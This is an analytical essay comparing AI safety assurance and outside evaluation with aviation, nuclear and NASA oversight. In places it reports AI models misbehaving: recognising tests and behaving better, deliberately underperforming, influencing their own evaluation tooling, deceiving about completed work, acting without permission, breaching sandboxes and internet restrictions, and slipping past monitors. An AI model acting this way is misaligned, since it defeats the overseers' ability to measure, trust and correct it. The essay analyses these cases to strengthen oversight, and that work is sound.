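An AI developer can collect clean runs faster than an aircraft maker can collect flight hours, because it can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to reach the ultra-reliable range. But they added that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Deciding whether a model's answer was honest can be even harder.

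The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test inputs must be statistically representative of those in operation, and that a result from one environment does not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, then paused access after they saw failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. A model that keeps trying for hours has more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a short test question. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of tasks in real use, and used the failures to write new evaluations.

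Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that notices signs of a test, such as an invented company or a password left in a suspiciously obvious place, may behave better than it otherwise would. If a model recognizes 240 of 300 tests and behaves well in those because it recognizes them, only the other 60 runs are evidence about its behavior elsewhere, and the bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to 3/60, or 5 percent. If it recognizes all 300, the runs put no limit on how often it fails outside a test. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognized, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

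OpenAI advised developers in September 2026 to track whether their models recognize tests and to set specific blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also advised keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning away from the automated graders that score it during training. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose one of the few places where test awareness might show.

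Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have a different weakness. If testers try 300 times to get a model to break into a computer network and fail every time, the 3/n bound applies only to the method they used. Someone with better prompts, tools or more patience might succeed with the same model, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. A model could also hold back deliberately. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) examined this possibility along with models that hide their goals.

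The measuring equipment can be suspect too. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an opinion essay, cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the equipment meant to measure it. An aircraft inspector would not accept a gauge that the part under inspection had helped to repair, though the essay doesn't show that the model influenced its own evaluation.

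Testers also can't rely on the previous model's results. In conventional engineering, a small change to a trusted design usually doesn't make it less reliable. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, was more deceptive about what it had done and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's evaluations detected the problem and it cancelled the release, but the case shows why each new model needs its own clean runs.

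### Layers of protection

If testing can't establish that a model is safe, a developer might calculate from the design, as aircraft engineers do. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something close to this. They think that testing AI models without understanding how they work gives "very low confidence". They suggest surrounding a model with guards, simpler programs that engineers can check thoroughly and that stop the model when it leaves a safe region. Nuclear reactor operators similarly rely on a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, and don't need to follow every event in the core.

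OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed-off computers where a model works), monitoring, and training the model to behave. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model. It wrote that its models' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

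Safety layers help most if they fail independently. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one attempt out of 100 and a monitor misses one escape out of 100. If these failures are independent, the chance that both happen is one in 10,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the chance is one in 200. Separate teams of programmers ran into the same problem, and a model can also look for a way past the safeguards. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but can't make the layers fail independently.

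A guard also has to be able to recognize trouble. Checking whether a model has misled someone is much harder than checking whether it has connected to the internet, which is fairly simple.

### What developers and standard-setters specify

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products stay within that level. In AI, she found loosely defined conditions that may lead to loosely defined actions.

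The conditions mostly come from developers' safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies, the first of which appeared in September 2023. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, the commitment also covers development. An assurance team can test whether a model has reached the threshold, but whether the risks have been "sufficiently" minimized is a judgment, and two honest reviewers could disagree about it after looking at the same evidence.

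OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Management standards cover how a company runs its processes, and a company can follow one closely without knowing whether its product is safe. NASA's use of the management standard ISO 9000 to justify fewer shuttle inspections shows the risk of relying on them. Public rules don't settle how to measure safety either. According to the essay on the Apollo program, the EU's AI Act legally requires evaluation without defining it technically, and the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST leaves open how much evaluation is enough.

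In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards on measuring capabilities, supervising automated research and reporting incidents (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). It said the standards would not automatically create licenses or mandatory reviews before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

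By December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had made a more specific proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they proposed shared limits on capability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed a limit. The main measure would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations.

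Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a number. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also couldn't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they came from the company's internal code. The proposal didn't settle how the limit would be enforced. A safety standard also needs more than a limit on capability, which determines when a developer must produce evidence but not how much.

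Some AI requirements are already clear enough for an inspector to check. By November 2026, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access, and staff can check that rule and record any breach of it. An agent had earlier breached the company's internet restrictions by querying a public chatbot during training, which led OpenAI to pause training on its most capable models. AI safety teams can therefore check some of how a developer handles its models against clear rules. The skeptic's claim that they have nothing to check against remains largely true for how likely a model is to do serious harm.

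### Gaps in industry's own standards

Industrial safety offices have faced the same difficulty. Shuttle engineers knew that a damaged O-ring departed from the design, but they had no settled criterion for how much damage a ring could take, so an inspector could measure the damage and still not know whether the next launch was safe. Later, they had no settled criterion for foam striking the shuttle either.

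Refinery rules mostly set goals. OSHA's process safety rule requires a company to analyze its hazards, keep its equipment sound and audit its own compliance, but it sets no numerical limit on how often explosions may occur. The company works out most of the details and checks itself against its own procedures, and an AI developer with a safety framework does something quite similar. Refinery engineers have the advantage of knowing how hydrocarbons burn and how steel corrodes, so they can say what a good procedure should achieve.

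### Safety cases

When no simple test exists, regulators in some industries ask the company for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power and proposes them for AI, either as self-regulation or under government rules. A safety case does not need an industry-wide numerical standard, because the developer states its claims and the evidence for each, and a reviewer can challenge any step.

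The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to cause the harm in question. The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) took this view of the models available before 2025. It held that they lacked the capabilities for risks such as irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability evaluations were therefore enough. This case gets harder to make as models improve. By August 2026, OpenAI had determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Once developers can no longer claim that a model is incapable, they have to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and evaluation awareness weakens the evidence for both.

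OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They recommend, for example, removing training examples that reward cheating, storing records of what agents did where nobody can alter them, and monitoring runs with a system that can pause them automatically. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unforeseen complexity.

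The commentator thezvi was unsure that this would be enough, but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and required a safety review before a model could advance from training to internal use or from internal use to release. It added that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which doesn't commit the company to a review by the group in every case.

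*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns of the main objection to safety cases, which is that asking someone to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer thought most of the benefit of safety cases would come from clearer thinking. Working on them had made him notice that a problem can be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur in deployment, which also follows from the rule of three.

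In 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the case had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible for it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they had little reason to search hard for hazards.

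Bloomfield and Rushby, early advocates of safety cases, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the chief dangers. They propose recording doubts in the case itself. A reviewer can attach an objection to any claim, and the authors must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute that. This would probably make an empty safety case easier to spot, if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to raise good objections. A company could still accept too many risks, but the case would list them.

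### Watching the waivers

The Columbia investigators could count NASA's waivers because NASA kept the fail-safe requirement in place while granting exceptions to it. The lesson for anyone observing an AI developer is to watch its waivers. A growing number of exceptions, or a lack of review, is a sign of eroding standards that outsiders can measure.

Waivers work less well when the developer writes its own standard. Suppose a safety framework requires a particular safeguard once a model reaches some threshold, and a new model reaches it before the safeguard is ready. The developer could release the model under a waiver, which would record what was missing and who accepted the risk. It could also raise the threshold, and an auditor who checked the model against the revised framework would then find nothing wrong.

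Developers sometimes rewrite their frameworks as their models reach the limits. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Anthropic had rewritten its own policy that February. A rewrite doesn't necessarily weaken a framework. OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development, and thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But a count of waivers would not show whether a rewrite had tightened or loosened the rules.

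A developer can also leave a threshold unwritten, and then it needs no waiver. According to the essay on the Apollo program, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before training models that needed the third level. One of its models reached the third level in May 2025, and the essay's author found ASL-4 still undefined in April 2026.

An outsider therefore has to follow both the text of the standard and the exceptions to it. Developers could make this easier by keeping every old version public, dating each change, and testing a new model against both the rule in force when its training began and the rule in force at release. Shared limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed would stop one company from changing a threshold alone. But their proposal allows the limits to be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows, so outsiders would still need to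 know who asked for a change and whose model was about to cross the old limit.

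## Outside authority: licences, inspectors and voluntary evaluators

An AI developer can rewrite a safety framework it wrote itself, but an aircraft maker has to meet government rules that it can't change. It can't deliver an aircraft until the government issues a licence confirming that the aircraft meets those rules. The licence requirement also strengthens the position of the company's own safety staff.

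### What a license does inside the company

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs three approvals from the FAA: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The company and the FAA first settle which regulations apply to the design. The company then proposes how to show that the design meets each one, for instance by a test or a calculation, and its engineers do the work. For every requirement, somebody must make a "finding of compliance", a formal judgment that the evidence is good enough. The FAA issues the type certificate when the findings are complete.

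Without a licensing system, an engineer at the company who thought one of the tests didn't support the claim would have to persuade her managers that the danger justified the cost of fixing the problem. Under a licensing system, the item stays open and the company can't deliver the aircraft until somebody resolves it. Airlines pay most of the price on delivery, so an open item soon becomes expensive, and the managers have to deal with her objection even if they think she is wrong.

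A licence can also give a company a reason to hide things. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving to the 737 MAX needed simulator training. The FAA decided whether they needed it, so Boeing had a financial interest in what the FAA learned about the new flight-control software.

Nuclear regulation protects the internal safety office more directly. The quality assurance rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require a plant's owner to give its quality staff "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", and compliance is a condition of the plant's licence. NASA's safety offices would have struggled to meet that rule because they reported to the managers whose work they checked.

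### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear power site. These inspectors are federal employees with offices inside the plant. They visit the control room, watch tests, sit in on planning meetings and read the reports workers file about problems. A plant manager who ignores one of these reports therefore knows that an outsider may have read it.

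NRC regulations require plant owners to give resident inspectors rent-free office space. Owners must also give them immediate and unfettered access, equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and followed the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Inspectors generally stay at one site for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They can't order a change on their own judgment. They report violations to the NRC, which can fine the owner, order the plant to shut down or suspend its license.

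Inspectors also depend on what workers are willing to tell them. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids a plant's owner or its contractors to punish an employee for giving the NRC information about possible violations. It also protects employees who raise the matter only with their employer, and those who refuse to break the rules. It bans any employment contract or settlement that would discourage someone from talking to the NRC.

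An employer may still fire a worker who has contacted the NRC if it has a legitimate reason unconnected with the contact. But the worker can challenge that reason before the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them with back pay. If the worker shows that the contact contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The NRC can separately penalize the owner.

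These arrangements have governed American plants for decades, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reduce burdens in its reactor oversight system.

### Spaceflight without a licensor

Some industrial safety offices had no outside regulator. NASA had none for Challenger or Columbia, and it still approves its own crewed flights. American law requires commercial companies to get an FAA license for a launch but exempts the government's own launches. No regulator could refuse approval when NASA's managers decided to fly despite seal damage. The booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had to sign a launch recommendation for Challenger, but NASA was its customer. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers signed against the advice of their own engineers.

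Congress created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel reports to NASA and Congress, but neither has to follow its advice. After the Columbia investigators criticized the panel in 2003, every member resigned.

The FAA can refuse a launch license for a commercial spacecraft to protect the public on the ground, and it uses that power. But since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from regulating the design or operation of these spacecraft for the safety of the people on board, because lawmakers wanted the young industry to gain experience first. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently in 2024, when it moved the end date to January 1, 2028. The FAA can still regulate a design feature or practice that has already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Operators must tell passengers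 in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for them, and passengers must consent to the risk.

When NASA buys seats on a private spacecraft, it sets its own requirements and certifies the vehicle for its astronauts. No regulator provides equivalent protection for private customers on the same type of vehicle.

The two disasters that people cite most often against AI developers, Challenger and Columbia, both happened in an organization that, like an AI developer, decided for itself whether to go ahead. In this respect, the shuttle program is a closer precedent than skeptics acknowledge. It is also a warning about what regulation is likely to look like in a young industry that lawmakers don't want to slow down.

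### Who certified the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to make every finding of compliance itself, so under delegated certification, manufacturers' own employees make some findings on its behalf. At Boeing, around 1,500 people belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. The "authorized representatives" in the unit were supposed to act for the FAA when they judged compliance, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

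The arrangement made some sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. American airliners also became very safe while manufacturers' employees made most of the findings. But representatives who had to report uncomfortable facts to the FAA also depended on Boeing managers for promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House transportation committee, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences if they reported it.

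According to the committee's report, Boeing employees discussed at a 2013 meeting how to describe the software that later pushed down the noses of the two aircraft that crashed. They noted that presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, and decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed with the plan. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives learned of this, and none told the FAA.

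Boeing later made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds. By then the FAA had delegated approval of this part of the aircraft to Boeing. Several FAA officials who dealt with the MAX learned of the software's full power only after the first crash. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which was its critical weakness.

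FAA managers sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists in two disputes. In one, several specialists objected that the MAX's rudder cables lacked enough protection against fragments from a failing engine. The other concerned lightning protection on Boeing's 787. A law that only strengthened the FAA against Boeing wouldn't have helped in either case, because the people who overruled the specialists worked for the FAA.

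The FAA also failed to act decisively after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Its own analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed three months after the analysis. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

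Once the FAA grounded the aircraft, Boeing could not deliver it or return it to service without the agency's approval. Licensing had not prevented the accidents, but it allowed the FAA to keep the aircraft out of service for 20 months and require Boeing to change the software so that it compared two sensors. In December 2020, Congress also required the FAA to approve the people at manufacturers who make findings, and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them.

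### What the law requires of AI developers

As of December 2026, no American or European law requires frontier models to have anything like an aircraft's type certificate, so developers can release them without official approval. The laws differ in what authorities can do after release and in how much they help people working inside the developers.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving outsiders a way to stop a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself or through independent experts. It can't hold up a release in advance, but it can call on a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,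 whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not let the state block a release. But the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework, and assurance staff can cite that penalty in an argument. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law counts only companies with revenue above $500 million as large developers. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

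SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not reports to private evaluators. An employee who tells a nonprofit assessor about a danger can't rely on this law the way a nuclear worker who tells a resident inspector can rely on Section 50.7.

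New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. The act now requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Developers don't need the office's permission to release a model.

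Other state measures involve outside reviewers. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, developers could ask private bodies recognized by the state to certify their safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about them. Neither bill gave the state or the auditors the power to block a release. Illinois has gone beyond disclosure with a law requiring independent audits, which is different from requiring developers to wait for approval.

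Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed that requirement in September 2026, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

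Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a variation on the bill that later leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought Anthropic's version was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law, given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin objected that it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block the development or deployment of a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length, pointing to the company's support for SB 53 and its delay of a powerful model. The federal government didn't yet have the power they were arguing over.

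Courts offer another kind of outside authority, but they usually act after harm has occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A lawsuit can make managers more careful, but it does not give the safety team the power to withhold approval of an upcoming release.

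### Evaluators by invitation

Developers have offered embedded evaluators in place of inspectors. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Amodei promised such access in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page document leaves open how evaluators should work. The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force.

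METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of its post. In September, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

At first, the companies' negotiating positions did not match their public promises. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. By October 8, Anthropic's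 position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. Details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model behaves badly, but they are also valuable to competitors. An evaluator who leaves them out protects the company's business but may leave readers unable to judge the conclusion.

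#### Anthropic's terms with METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

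Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

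METR's review of that August report shows what an outsider with private access can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public got this verdict without most of the evidence. The complaint is fair, but without METR the public wouldn't have known that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two.

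#### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes the internal workings of models), each on different terms.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will test whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether evaluations can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

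Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This reverses the nuclear rule, which forbids the company to announce that the inspector is in the building.

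Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete report. The ban on publishing matters because the models that most need outside scrutiny may be those the public hasn't seen.

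METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to describe as oversight. It is closer to research than to assurance, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug and improve models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

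Critics judged the program mainly against Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted that promise with a pilot that looked much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz seems right both to welcome the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them at all, and to hold that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

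### The dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) carried the company's first statement, in which OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures.

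Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the July breach of Hugging Face. He wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

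Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took the company to be hinting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

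OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on October 9, writing that a thorough investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also promised to go ahead with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

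An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and a sincere critic can also break a rule. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about five weeks later, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

If a nuclear plant worker had made the same complaint after talking to the NRC, an official outside the company would have had to weigh the evidence. METR has no such standing. The three people's former colleagues now know that OpenAI decides which conversations with an evaluator are acceptable and need not explain its decision publicly. Some will probably be more cautious with the next evaluator, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

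### An embedded evaluator beside a resident inspector

The promise of "employee-like access" closely resembles the NRC's rule. The table compares the arrangements on the four points where people most often draw the parallel.

| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Immediate and equivalent to a plant employee's, by regulation | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, except for customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, which OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
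| Tenure | Up to about seven years at one site | "Ongoing", by the company's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Pay | Federal salary | METR accepts no payment | Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports and rules on claims of confidentiality | No company veto, but redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

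METR's access at Anthropic is fairly close to a resident inspector's, while the OpenAI pilots gave well short of that. Six weeks is also very little time to learn how a large organization works. An inspector who stays for years can notice that a problem keeps coming back or that a regular meeting has stopped. A short visit may find a bad model, but it is poorly suited to finding a gradual decline in safety practices.

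Nuclear plants pay for their inspectors through fees that fund most of the NRC's budget. But the law sets the fees, and a plant can't reduce them by asking for a more lenient inspector. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. The evaluators argued in their open letter that an assessor should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a condition that would exclude Accenture, whatever the quality of its work.

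METR is freer than an NRC inspector to reach its own conclusions and make them public. An inspector's conclusions go through the agency's managers, who can soften them, as FAA managers overruled their own specialists. But the NRC can impose a fine or a shutdown based on a finding, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

Every entry in the evaluators' columns also depends on the company's continued consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points to METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The concern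 about these ties is reasonable, but the field is small, and a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a frontier developer might exclude most people who could do the work. The NRC has a similar problem, since many people who understand reactors learned about them in the industry.

### Do dependent overseers stop checking?

Boeing's representatives kept testing and analyzing, and someone at Boeing asked the right question about the single sensor. The process failed because an uncomfortable finding did not reach a person with both the power and the will to act on it. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual lesson from Boeing and NASA, which is that overseers who depend on a company eventually stop checking it.

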